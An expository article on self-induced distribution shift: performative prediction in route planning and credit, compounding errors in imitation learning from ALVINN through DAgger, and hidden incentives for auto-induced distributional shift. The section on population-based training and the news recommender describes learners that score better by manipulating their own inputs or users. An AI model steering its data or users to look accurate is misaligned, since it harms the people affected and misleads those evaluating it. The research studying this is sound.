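# Self-induced distribution shift: compounding errors in imitation learning, performative prediction and incentives to change the data

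## What does it mean for a model to change its own data?

Self-induced distribution shift is a change in the data a machine-learning model later encounters, caused by the model's own predictions or actions. For example, a driving program that learned from a human and steers a little too far left soon gets camera images from the edge of the road, where the human never drove. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) describe a bank that predicts a borrower will default, charges more interest because of that prediction, and so makes the default more likely.

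Three bodies of research deal with such effects. In imitation learning, a system learns a task from an expert's demonstrations, and its small mistakes lead to situations the demonstrations didn't cover. Performative prediction covers forecasts that change the outcomes they predict, usually where the model's owner then retrains it on the changed outcomes. Work on auto-induced distributional shift concerns incentives, in particular when a learner can score better by changing its inputs than by predicting them well.

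### One fixed distribution

Supervised learning fits a model to past examples, each pairing features $x$ with an outcome $y$, so that the model can predict $y$ in new cases. The theory assumes that past examples and new cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution (the "i.i.d." assumption, for independent and identically distributed). If that holds, the error on a held-out sample of old data is a fair estimate of the error after release. Under this assumption, releasing the model cannot affect the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey that shares its main title with the 2020 paper, describe the assumed data source as "impervious to any model's predictions".

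A route planner can change the traffic it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a crowd driving home from a concert. An accident partly blocks the main road, and a navigation app predicts that a small country road will be faster. So many drivers follow the app's advice that the country road jams.

Suppose a hundred cars leave the concert. The main road takes 30 minutes regardless of traffic, and the country road takes 10 minutes plus 0.4 minutes for each car on it. Before the app existed, only ten locals knew the short cut, so it took 14 minutes, and a model fitted to that history forecasts 14. Now all hundred drivers see the forecast and take the country road, which then takes 50 minutes. The model had no error on its training data, but it has an error of 36 minutes on the data its forecast produced. Retraining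 doesn't fix the problem, at least in this toy example. A model fitted to the jam forecasts 50 minutes, so everyone stays on the main road, and the empty country road would take only 10.

In a similar case in Scotland in September 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed the A9 as closed and recommended a single-lane road, which two-way traffic quickly overwhelmed, according to BGR's *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (2026). Some drivers had to reverse out. Only the jam on the recommended road counts as self-induced, because the initial mistake about the A9 was an ordinary error.

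In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome while raising the share of drivers who follow a navigation service from zero to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. In heavy traffic at full adoption, the number of road segments in use fell by 12 to 14% in Florence, 4 to 7% in Milan and 10 to 14% in Rome. Even so, some services cut Milan's CO₂ emissions by around a fifth, while one raised Rome's by 9%. The simulated services based their advice on typical traffic and never received data on the congestion that resulted, so the study shows how advice changes traffic but not how the changed traffic affects later advice.

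There is also field evidence that route advice moves traffic. Arora and Kreidieh (2026), in *The power of collaboration*, report an experiment in ten US cities in which Google Maps, on alternating days, steered trips away from about a hundred congested segments per city. The change altered the advice for under 2% of trips, and speeds on the targeted segments rose by about 2%. Because the days alternated, this is good evidence that the advice caused the increase. It is little evidence of how often ordinary advice creates jams, since the engineers designed this advice to relieve them.

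### Who caused the shift, and what shifted

Much distribution shift has causes other than the model. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, mention a crash predictor trained on summer data and then used in snow, which would have fallen whatever the model predicted. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) calls drift caused by the model "performative drift" and drift caused by anything else "intrinsic drift", and notes that one system can have both at once.

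Self-induced shift and shift from outside causes can look identical on a monitoring chart, because the error goes up in both. They differ in what happens after the model is fixed. Snow does not respond to a retrained crash predictor, whereas the concert traffic responds to every new forecast. Telling them apart requires a causal comparison between the data that arose and the data that would have arisen with a different model or no model. The alternating days in the Google experiment provide that comparison, but most deployed systems have nothing similar.

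A model can change which cases turn up, $P(x)$, or the outcomes a given case leads to, $P(y \mid x)$. If only $P(x)$ changes, this is called covariate shift. If $P(y \mid x)$ changes, it is called concept shift. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give hospital examples of each. A system that sorts arriving patients by urgency may change who comes to the hospital without changing the link between symptoms and illness (covariate shift). A model that flags patients at high risk of readmission may prompt follow-up care that keeps them at home, so the same patient record now goes with a lower risk (concept shift). A news recommender can cause both. As Krueger and colleagues point out, inflammatory content can drive moderate readers away, which changes the user base, and exposure to a false story can make the remaining readers find it more credible.

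Whether a change counts as concept shift or covariate shift depends on which features the model records. If the route planner records only the hour and the weather, the jam it causes is concept shift, because the same hour and weather now come with a very different travel time. If it also records the number of cars on the road, the jam is covariate shift, because the rule "10 minutes plus 0.4 per car" still holds and only the car count has changed. Kehrenberg and colleagues similarly suggest that the bank's model could condition its default forecast on the interest rate. This is only a partial fix, because borrowers may also rearrange their finances to suit the model.

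Self-induced shift is not bad in itself. The standard example, from Krueger and colleagues, is a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, the driver brakes and the predicted crash does not happen, which is the purpose of the system. Krueger and colleagues distinguish this from the news recommender by whether the change in the data serves the goal people had for the system.

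Accuracy doesn't reliably show which side of that line a system falls on. Naive scoring would count every warning that prevented a crash as a false alarm. Fybish and Susnjak describe the reverse case, in which a model predicts death, doctors then withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies, so the prediction counts as correct.

### The loss of one model on another's data

A *policy* is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. The *expert* is the policy that a learner tries to copy, such as a human driver or a slow but reliable planning program. The *horizon* $T$ is the number of steps in one run of the task. A *loss* $\ell$ is a number that scores one output, where lower is better. In imitation learning, the loss is often 1 when the learner's action differs from the expert's and 0 when it matches.

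The *induced distribution* $D(A)$ is the distribution of data that arises when model or policy $A$ is in use. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) defines it as the distribution of situations a policy visits, averaged over the $T$ steps of a run. Perdomo and colleagues define it as the population of features and outcomes that follows a model's deployment. Their basic version assumes that a model always produces the same data when deployed, regardless of what was deployed before. This assumption fails when, for example, drivers have learned to distrust an app, and later work relaxes it.

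With these in hand, nearly everything in the three literatures comes down to one quantity, the loss of model $B$ on the data that model $A$ induces:

$$L(B \mid A) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(A)}\,[\ell(z; B)].$$

Here $z$ is one data point. The whole subject lies in the choice of $A$.

Let $A$ be the expert. Then $L(B \mid \text{expert})$ measures $B$'s error in copying the expert in situations the expert reached. Behavioral cloning, which is supervised learning on recorded demonstrations, minimizes this loss. This is convenient because one recording can be used to score any number of candidates. But the loss leaves out the situations that $B$ will reach through its own mistakes, and in the worst case the total number of mistakes grows with the square of the horizon.

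An engineer who retrains on last month's data chooses $B$ to minimize $L(B \mid A)$, where $A$ is the previous model. In the concert example, if we label each model by its forecast, the retrained model has $L(50 \mid 14) = 0$ because it fits the jam perfectly. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produced returns the same model.

When $A$ is $B$ itself, $L(B \mid B)$ is the loss after deployment. Here $L(50 \mid 50) = 40$ minutes, because the forecast of 50 empties the road. This loss is harder to minimize than a loss on fixed data, because each candidate has to be run to produce its own data. Ross and colleagues also observe that the problem can lose convexity (the bowl shape that lets simple downhill search find the minimum) even when the loss is convex on any fixed set of situations.

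Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the last quantity in a way that explains a good deal:

$$L(B \mid B) = L(B \mid A) + \big[\,L(B \mid B) - L(B \mid A)\,\big].$$

The first term is ordinary *learning*, doing well on the data as it stands. The bracketed term is called *steering*, the part of the loss that comes from moving the data. In the concert example, steering adds 40 minutes to the loss. Steering can also be negative, which means a model can improve its score by making the world easier to predict. The algebra is trivial, but it shows that a low loss after deployment has two possible sources, and the loss alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

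### No-regret learning

When the data changes from round to round there is no fixed distribution and so no fixed "best achievable error" to aim at. Online learning, the study of learning over a sequence of rounds, uses a different yardstick. In round $i$ the learner commits to a policy $\pi_i$ and then sees a loss function $\ell_i$, which may differ every time. The learner is *no-regret* if

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\pi_i) \;-\; \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi) \;\le\; \rho_N, \qquad \rho_N \to 0 \text{ as } N \to \infty.$$

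The learner's average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. A learner with two policies, X and Y, could start with X and then pick whichever has the lower total loss so far (a rule known as Follow-The-Leader).

| Round | Loss of X | Loss of Y | Learner picks | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | X | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Y | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Y | 0.3 |
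| Average | 0.467 | 0.300 | | 0.433 |

The best single policy is Y, and the average regret is 0.433 − 0.300 = 0.133. If Y remains the best, the learner's total regret stays at the 0.4 from round 1, so its average regret after 100 rounds is 0.004. The learner would have done better with X in round 2, but regret doesn't count this because it compares the learner with a single policy used in every round. Low regret also doesn't guarantee low loss, because if every available policy is poor, a no-regret learner ends up doing about as poorly as the best of them.

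Ross and colleagues apply this to imitation by setting $\ell_i(\pi) = L(\pi \mid \pi_i)$, the loss of any policy $\pi$ on the situations that the current policy $\pi_i$ reached. The learner's own average loss is then the average of the terms $L(\pi_i \mid \pi_i)$, the quantity that is hard to minimize directly. In the benchmark, however, Y's score of 0.2 in round 1 comes from situations that X reached, and Y would have reached different ones if it had been running.

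### Symbols

The papers use the same letters for different quantities. The most confusing is $\varepsilon$, which is an error rate in imitation learning and a measure of the model's influence on its data in performative prediction.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the source papers |
|---|---|---|
| $D(A)$ | Data that arises when $A$ is in use | $d_\pi$ in Ross and colleagues, who keep $\mathcal{D}$ for the training set |
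| $L(B \mid A)$ | Loss of $B$ on $D(A)$ | $\mathrm{DPR}(A, B)$ in Perdomo and colleagues; $\mathrm{Risk}(B, \mathcal{D}(A))$ in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner |
| $T$ | Horizon | For Krueger and colleagues, also the number of training steps between selections |
| $\varepsilon$ | Error rate: chance per step that the learner departs from the expert, on the expert's situations unless stated otherwise | Sensitivity in Perdomo and colleagues |
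| $u$ | Recoverability: the most one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards | Same in Ross and colleagues |
| $\kappa$ | Sensitivity: how far $D$ can move per unit of change in the model's parameters | $\varepsilon$ in most papers on performative prediction |
| $\rho_N$ | Bound on average regret after $N$ rounds | $\gamma_N$ in Ross and colleagues; plain $\gamma$ is a discount rate in Krueger and colleagues |

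### Three time scales

A model can affect its data within a single run of a task. Its parameters stay fixed, but its action at one step changes what it observes at the next, as with the car that drifts towards the verge. This can go wrong within seconds, without any retraining. Imitation learning mostly deals with this timescale.

The feedback loop is slower across rounds of retraining than within a single run, and it passes through people and institutions. For example, a bank deploys a credit model, borrowers respond over months, and the next model is trained on the resulting data. The data can shift this way even when each prediction is a one-off and not part of a sequence of decisions.

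Selection among learners is the least obvious route. Krueger and colleagues study population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. Each learner may be myopic, meaning that its own training rewards only the immediate result of each output and not any effect on later inputs. But if a learner happens to make its future inputs easier, it scores better at the next comparison and is more likely to be copied. Selection can therefore introduce an incentive to change the inputs that is absent from each learner's own training. An engineer who compares two deployed recommenders for a month and keeps the one that predicts clicks better is presumably running a small version of the same selection by hand.

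## How fast do a cloned policy's mistakes compound?

Behavioral cloning minimizes $L(\pi \mid \text{expert})$, but the policy's performance in use depends on $L(\pi \mid \pi)$. The second can be much larger than the first, and there is a theorem on how much larger.

### ALVINN

An early road test of the idea was ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. The first version, which Pomerleau described in *ALVINN* (1988), learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, seen from many positions and angles, rather than from a driver. The target for each picture was the curve that would bring the van to the center of the road 7 meters ahead. On new simulated pictures, the network's answer was within two of the 45 steering units from the correct one about 90% of the time. It also drove the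 van along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second.

Generating the pictures was slow, and a network trained on gentle simulated bends made mistakes on sharp real ones. An alternative was to train on camera images from a human's drive. But Pomerleau already saw in 1988 that the network would need examples of returning to the center of the road after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving. A competent driver stays near the center and so doesn't provide examples of recovery.

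Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) addressed this by generating the missing images. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for five minutes while the network trained on the current camera image and the driver's steering direction. Software shifted each image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 meters, so that the van appeared up to 1.75 meters off-center. It moved nearby parts of the road farther than distant parts to keep the perspective right.

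Each shifted image also needed a new steering target, because the driver's direction was wrong for a van in the shifted position. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), Pomerleau found the point the driver was steering towards, a fixed distance ahead, and set the target to the direction that led there from the shifted position. If the image made the van look a meter too far left, the target was a turn to the right. The version in that paper also rotated the images by up to 6 degrees.

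Networks trained this way drove for up to half a mile on stretches of road that were not in their training data, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Neither paper compares them with a network trained on the unshifted images alone, so it is unclear how much the shifts contributed. The method also requires knowing where the camera is relative to the ground and having a rule for computing what the driver would have done from a different position. In most tasks nobody has such a rule, which is why people use demonstrations.

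### The quadratic bound

Two decades after ALVINN, Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how much damage the drift can do. Suppose each step of a task has a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost when policy $\pi$ runs for $T$ steps. The expert is $\pi^*$, and $\varepsilon$ is the learner's error rate per step on the expert's situations. Then

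$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

In ordinary supervised learning, we would expect about $T\varepsilon$ mistakes in $T$ predictions. The proof shows where the extra factor of $T$ comes from, and it is easiest to follow when the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the learner's error rate at step $t$, measured on the situations the expert encounters at that step. These rates average to $\varepsilon$, so they add up to $T\varepsilon$.

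1. Imagine that the expert and the learner start from the same place and have the same luck. As long as the learner keeps choosing the expert's action, both are in the same situation. The learner's first slip therefore happens in a situation that the expert also reached, and the chance that it happens at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$.
2. The chance that the learner has slipped at or before step $t$ is then at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$, which is at most $T\varepsilon$.
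3. A learner that hasn't slipped yet pays the same cost at step $t$ as the expert. A learner that has slipped pays at most 1, because no step can cost more. So the expected extra cost at step $t$ is at most $T\varepsilon$.
4. There are $T$ steps, so the extra cost of the whole run is at most $T \times T\varepsilon = T^2\varepsilon$.

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the policy can make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps that one mistake can disrupt.

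Step 2 overestimates the loss because it counts slips against early steps even when those slips could only come later. If the error rate is the same at every step, the chance of having slipped by step $t$ is about $t\varepsilon$, and the total is about half of $T^2\varepsilon$. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) give a short version of the argument for this case in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. The first slip comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and if the learner never recovers, it loses the reward from the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the expected loss is 4.9, compared with the bound of $T^2\varepsilon = 10$.

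They also cap the bound at $T$, since the total cost of a run of $T$ steps can't exceed $T$. The later ALVINN networks processed 25 images a second, so a half-mile drive at 20 miles per hour has a horizon of 2,250 steering decisions. Unless the error rate is below 1 in 2,250, the bound for such a drive is just $T$, which we would know without the theorem.

### Tasks that reach quadratic growth

An upper bound might be loose everywhere, and a cleverer proof might then have removed the second factor of $T$. Ross and Bagnell ruled this out with an example that reaches the bound. The task starts at a fork. The expert takes the good branch and stays on it. The learner takes the wrong branch with probability $T\varepsilon$, after which every step costs 1, and on the good branch it copies the expert perfectly. The fork is only one of the $T$ steps in an expert run, so the learner's average error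 rate on the expert's situations is $T\varepsilon / T = \varepsilon$. As Ross and colleagues report, its total cost is

$$J(\pi) = (1-\varepsilon T)\,J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the learner goes wrong at the fork in one run out of ten and then incurs a cost of 1 at each of the 100 steps. If the expert's cost is zero, the learner's expected cost is 10, the full $T^2\varepsilon$. The cost is this high because all of the learner's errors occur when they do the most harm, which the average $\varepsilon$ doesn't show.

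The mistakes don't have to be concentrated in this way to compound. An older example by Matti Kääriäinen, from 2006, concerns a program that predicts a sequence one output at a time. During training, its input is the correct previous output, and its error rate is $\varepsilon$. In use, its input is its own previous output. According to Ross and colleagues, the expected number of mistakes over $T$ outputs can then be

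$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

A simple copying task produces this formula. Let the correct sequence be all zeros, and let the predictor copy its input, except that with probability $\varepsilon$ it flips a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ when given correct inputs, but when given its own outputs, it keeps copying a wrong digit until another flip corrects it. Output $t$ is therefore wrong whenever the number of flips so far is odd, which has probability $\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-(1-2\varepsilon)^t\right)$. Summing this probability over $t = 1, \dots, T$ gives the formula.

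For $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the middle term is $(1 - 0.998^{101})/0.004 \approx 45.77$, so the expected number of mistakes is $50 - 45.77 + 0.5 \approx 4.7$. If one mistake didn't lead to others, the expected number would be $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$, about 47 times fewer. About nine runs in ten contain no flip and so no mistakes, and the rest average about 50 mistakes each.

The same calculation for other horizons, with $\varepsilon$ still at 0.001, looks like this:

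| Horizon $T$ | Mistakes if errors were independent ($T\varepsilon$) | Expected mistakes in the copying task | Bound ($T^2\varepsilon$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 4,750 | 100,000 |

The number of mistakes grows 87-fold when the number of steps rises from 10 to 100, close to the 100-fold increase that quadratic growth would give. Growth then slows because a digit that has flipped many times is wrong only half the time. At 10,000 steps, the bound is ten times the number of outputs.

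These examples show that a policy with error rate $\varepsilon$ *can* do this badly, but not that behavioral cloning would produce such a policy. In Ross and Bagnell's example, the error at the fork is built into the construction rather than produced by training. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning a single expert run on that example gives a policy that does as well as the expert, because the run shows which branch the expert takes.

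### Why most tasks are more forgiving

The proof assumes the maximum cost at every step after a slip, as if recovery were impossible. The theorem still holds when recovery is possible, but the true cost may be far below the bound. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) recommends reading $T$ as an "effective time horizon", roughly how long a mistake continues to have consequences, rather than as the number of decisions. If a bad turn of the wheel typically leads to five bad steps before the car is back in its lane, a 100-step drive with an error rate of 0.001 has an extra cost of around $5 \times 100 \times 0.001 = 0.5$, instead of $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$. A later refinement of the theorem makes this precise with a measure of recoverability.

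The bound is far too pessimistic for ALVINN. The 1988 network missed by more than two steering units on about one in ten new simulated pictures. If we count those misses as slips, then $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the bound exceeds the worst possible cost after ten steps, yet the van completed its 400 meters. The comparison is loose, because the pictures were simulated and many of the misses may have been harmless. Still, the result is what one would expect at walking pace, since a slightly wrong command moves the van only a few centimeters and the network, which had trained on plenty of off-center views, can correct the error at the next image.

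The quadratic growth applies to tasks whose penalties add up at each step, such as a penalty for time spent off the road. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) adapts the proof to tasks with a single penalty at the final step, 0 for success or 1 for failure. A mistake can then add at most 1 to the total, however early it comes, and the bound falls to $T\varepsilon$. So for a robot arm that either places the part or doesn't, the added chance of failure grows at most linearly with the length of the task.

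The bound would also need to be rescaled for a task where the penalty for a single step can exceed 1. If a crash has a penalty of 50, the worst case is $50\,T^2\varepsilon$.

### More demonstrations of the same kind

If recording more driving lowers $\varepsilon$, the bound falls in proportion, but the bound also grows with the square of the horizon, so long tasks need very low error rates. The theorem guarantees an extra cost below 0.1 over 100 steps only if the error rate is below 0.00001, a hundredth of what would be enough if errors were independent. If the horizon doubles, the error rate must fall to a quarter to keep the same guarantee.

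There may also be a limit to how far more data can reduce $\varepsilon$. If a task has a modest number of distinct situations and the expert is consistent, enough recordings will eventually cover everything the expert does. Camera images are too varied for that, and the model class may be unable to match the expert everywhere. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners with this limitation and describes quadratically compounding errors as the obstacle for cloning.

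Bagnell, a co-author of the theorem, gives an example from a driving video game in which a program learned to steer from screenshots of a person's play. The cloned policy fell off the track three or four times per lap, and more demonstrations didn't fix this. It failed because the recordings lacked examples of what to do in the situations the policy got itself into. Its error on held-out screenshots was close to its training error, which rules out overfitting. The model was also strong enough, because the same approach drove with almost no falls when trained with DAgger, a method in which the teacher supplies corrections in situations the learner has reached itself. The example covers only one game and a simple linear model, but it separates these explanations well.

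Recording extra laps doesn't fix this. If one frame in 10,000 shows the car near the edge of the road, steering the wrong way in every such frame adds only 0.0001 to a policy's error rate, so correcting the mistake barely lowers the average training loss. Doubling the length of the recording doubles the number of edge frames, but their share of the data and their weight in the average loss stay the same. A more skillful driver makes the problem worse, because an even smaller share of frames shows the car near the edge. If the driver never goes there, a policy can have an error rate of zero on the expert's situations and still have learned nothing about what to do near the edge.

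ALVINN had a similar gap in its training data, but for a different reason. Pomerleau trained one network on a dirt road with a ditch along its right side, and it drove well in that direction. When the van came back the other way, it swerved from side to side. The road surface was hard to tell from its surroundings, so the network had learned to steer mainly by the ditch, which was now on the left. A person turned the van around, so this shift was not self-induced. But more laps in the original direction would have helped little, because the ditch would always have been on the right, just as more examples of centered driving do little to help a policy that has drifted.

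## Does asking the expert about the learner's own states help?

One way to get the missing examples of recovery is to let the learner drive and record what the expert would have done in the situations (or *states*) that the learner reaches. But this is circular, because those states depend on the learner's policy, and training on them changes the policy and therefore the states it reaches.

### Forerunners

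Forward training, which Ross and Bagnell introduced, avoids this circularity by training a separate policy for each step. The step-1 policy learns what the expert does in the starting states. Running it produces the states for step 2, the expert supplies actions for the step-2 policy to learn, and so on. Each policy trains on exactly the states it will meet, but the half-mile ALVINN drive would need 2,250 policies. *Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) presents SEARN, a method developed for tasks such as labeling the words of a sentence in order. SEARN uses the expert at first and gradually shifts to the learner. Each round trains a new classifier on the states that the current policy reaches. From then on, the new classifier makes each decision with a small probability $\beta$, and otherwise the old policy does. SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning)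 is Ross and Bagnell's similar method for imitation. The small steps keep the states from changing much between rounds but make progress slow. SEARN's guarantee uses $\beta = 1/T^3$ and $2T^3 \ln T$ rounds, which is about 9 million rounds for $T = 100$. Daumé and colleagues call these values pessimistic and choose $\beta$ by testing on held-out data. Both methods also end with a random mixture of policies, which may pick a bad one at any step.

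### DAgger

Ross and colleagues replaced the mixture with a single policy trained on everything collected so far. Their method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), has these steps:

1. Let the expert perform the task, record each state with the expert's action, and train a first policy on the recording.
2. Run the current policy. Optionally, let the expert take control at each step with probability $\beta_i$, where $i$ is the round.
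3. Record what the expert would do in every state of these runs, including the states where the learner was in control.
4. Add these records to the data from all earlier rounds.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for $N$ rounds, then test the policies and keep the best one.

Early policies may spend much of their time in states that a better policy would never reach, such as the grass beside the road. Giving the expert a share $\beta_i$ of the control in round $i$ keeps these runs closer to sensible driving. The share has to shrink because the guarantee requires the average of $\beta_i$ over the rounds to go to zero. Halving it every round is enough. The simplest schedule, in which the expert drives in round 1 and the learner drives from then on, also meets this condition, and Ross and colleagues report that it often works best.

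Keeping the old data also matters. A policy trained only on data from its predecessor's driving near the edge of the road could lose the ability to drive in the center, and the next round might produce the opposite problem. Ross and colleagues saw this kind of instability in a video game when they ran SEARN with $\beta = 1$, so that each round's policy completely replaced the last.

### Why one of the policies must be good

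The proof applies no-regret learning to the losses $L(\pi \mid \pi_i)$, where $\pi_i$ is the policy of round $i$. Suppose first that the expert never takes control.

1. In round $i$, the learner commits to $\pi_i$, runs it, and incurs the loss $L(\pi_i \mid \pi_i)$, its loss in use.
2. Training on all the data so far means picking the policy with the lowest total loss over past rounds, which is the Follow-The-Leader rule. That rule is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with no flat stretches). Therefore

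$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\pi_i \mid \pi_i) \;\le\; \varepsilon_N + \rho_N, \qquad \varepsilon_N = \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\pi \mid \pi_i).$$

3. The lowest of $N$ numbers can't exceed their average. So at least one policy in the sequence has a loss of at most $\varepsilon_N + \rho_N$ on the states it induces itself.

The proof doesn't require a model of how the states depend on the policy, because a no-regret guarantee holds for any sequence of losses, even one that an adversary picks. It therefore also holds when the learner's own behavior determines the next loss.

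Expert control in step 2 adds a correction. A run of $T$ steps contains no expert action with probability $(1-\beta_i)^T$, which is at least $1 - T\beta_i$, so the mixed runs resemble the learner's own runs once $\beta_i$ is well below $1/T$. If $T = 100$ and $\beta_i$ halves every round, it falls below $1/100$ in round 8. The first seven rounds may be misleading, but their weight in the average shrinks as $N$ grows.

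The benchmark $\varepsilon_N$ can be high, because a simple model may be unable to copy the expert in all the states that the learners visited, including the strange ones from early rounds. The guarantee also holds only for at least one policy in the sequence, not necessarily the last, so step 6 tests them all. The losses of neural networks generally aren't convex, so for most current robot policies the theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee its performance.

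The theory also requires far more rounds than were needed in practice. With unlimited runs per round, Ross and colleagues' analysis requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$. With only a few runs per round, their basic analysis requires a number proportional to $T^2$, on the order of a million for a task of 1,000 steps. In their racing experiment, where a lap takes about 1,000 steps, 15 rounds of one lap each were enough.

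### From errors to cost

A low error rate is only useful if errors are cheap. Ross and colleagues measure this by recoverability, $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the learner's error rate on its *own* states. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. If E is a step taken by the expert and L is a step taken by the learner, a three-step task gives four runs to compare: EEE, LEE, LLE and LLL. EEE has the expert's cost and LLL has the learner's, so the gap between them is the sum of the three changes in cost from each run to the next.

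LEE and LLE differ only in who acts at step 2. The learner controls step 1 in both runs, so both reach step 2 in the learner's distribution of states, and the expert controls step 3 in both. If the learner picks the expert's action at step 2, the cost is the same, and if it picks another, the cost rises by at most $u$. Switching from LEE to LLE therefore raises the cost by at most $u$ times the learner's error rate at step 2. Adding up these bounds for all $T$ steps gives $uT\varepsilon$.

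The car that needs five bad steps to get back into its lane has $u = 5$, and doubling the length of the drive only doubles the bound. If the road runs along a cliff, one wrong turn can make every remaining step bad, and $u$ is about $T$. The bound is then about $T^2\varepsilon$, as in the theorem for cloning, and doubling the length quadruples it. Expert labels from below the cliff don't help because no action there gets the car back on the road.

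The two bounds are not quite comparable, because $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the expert's states in one and on the learner's states in the other. A policy trained without examples from the edge of the road may have an error rate of 0.001 on the expert's states and 0.3 on its own. DAgger makes the error rate on the learner's states small.

The cliff is also a little less hopeless than the bound suggests. $u$ is the cost of the worst action in any state the learner reaches, and only the final turn over the edge costs that much. A wrong turn two meters from the edge does little harm if the next action corrects it, and DAgger supplies examples of that correction. Still, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to Guide Your Learner* that the assumption of a small $u$ often fails in risky tasks. In their method, AdapMen, the expert takes control whenever the learner's intended action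 would cost more than a threshold $p$. The extra cost is then at most $pT + \delta\varepsilon T^2$, where $\delta$ is the share of steps at which the expert takes over and $\varepsilon$ is the learner's error rate on the data from those steps. With $T = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $p = 0.005$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is 1, compared with 10 for $T^2\varepsilon$. A higher threshold lowers $\delta$ but lets the learner make more small errors. Nobody knows the exact cost of an action in advance, so the practical version uses a criterion calculated from the expert's actions.

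### The 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a reading task. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, the program steered a kart at fixed speed around a track that floats in space, using a linear function of the pixels of a shrunken screenshot. A person supplied the correct steering, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 data points. The cloned policy did not improve with more laps. SMILe still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. The theory is most favorable when mistakes are recoverable, and here even the worst mistake was, because the game puts a fallen kart back in the center of the track.

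The second game was Super Mario Bros., in which Mario runs and jumps through a stage of about 4,250 units on average. The expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the result of every action, while the learner had only features of the screen image and of its own recent actions. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings didn't show what to do right next to an obstacle. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the planner then supplied the right buttons to press in those positions, and later policies got free.

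After 20 rounds of 5,000 data points each, DAgger's Mario covered an average distance of 3,030 when the expert's share of control halved each round, and 2,980 when the expert controlled only the first round. Ross and colleagues think the small difference may arise because Mario got stuck in early runs, which filled the data with near-copies of one position. Occasional expert control would have freed him. Learning was much slower when the expert's share shrank by only a tenth per round. DAgger outperformed SMILe and every setting of SEARN they tried, but it still fell well short of finishing the average stage. Part of the shortfall may be due to information that only the planner had.

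The reading task was to recognize handwritten words one letter at a time, using each guess as an input for the next. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82% of characters right. One trained with the correct previous letter got 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained with the program's own guesses, got 85.5%. The gain is modest, and SEARN with large steps did about equally well. Ross and colleagues explain that the learner's own output affects only a small part of the input here, since 26 of the 154 input features encode the previous letter and the rest are pixels. The correct letters were also already in the dataset, so no expert had to provide new labels.

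### Experts who aren't in control

None of these experiments put anyone at risk, and in two of the three the expert was a program or an answer key. Using people and physical robots creates more problems. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) object in *DART* that correcting a robot state by state is tedious, that a half-trained robot can get into dangerous states, and that retraining after every round takes a lot of computation.

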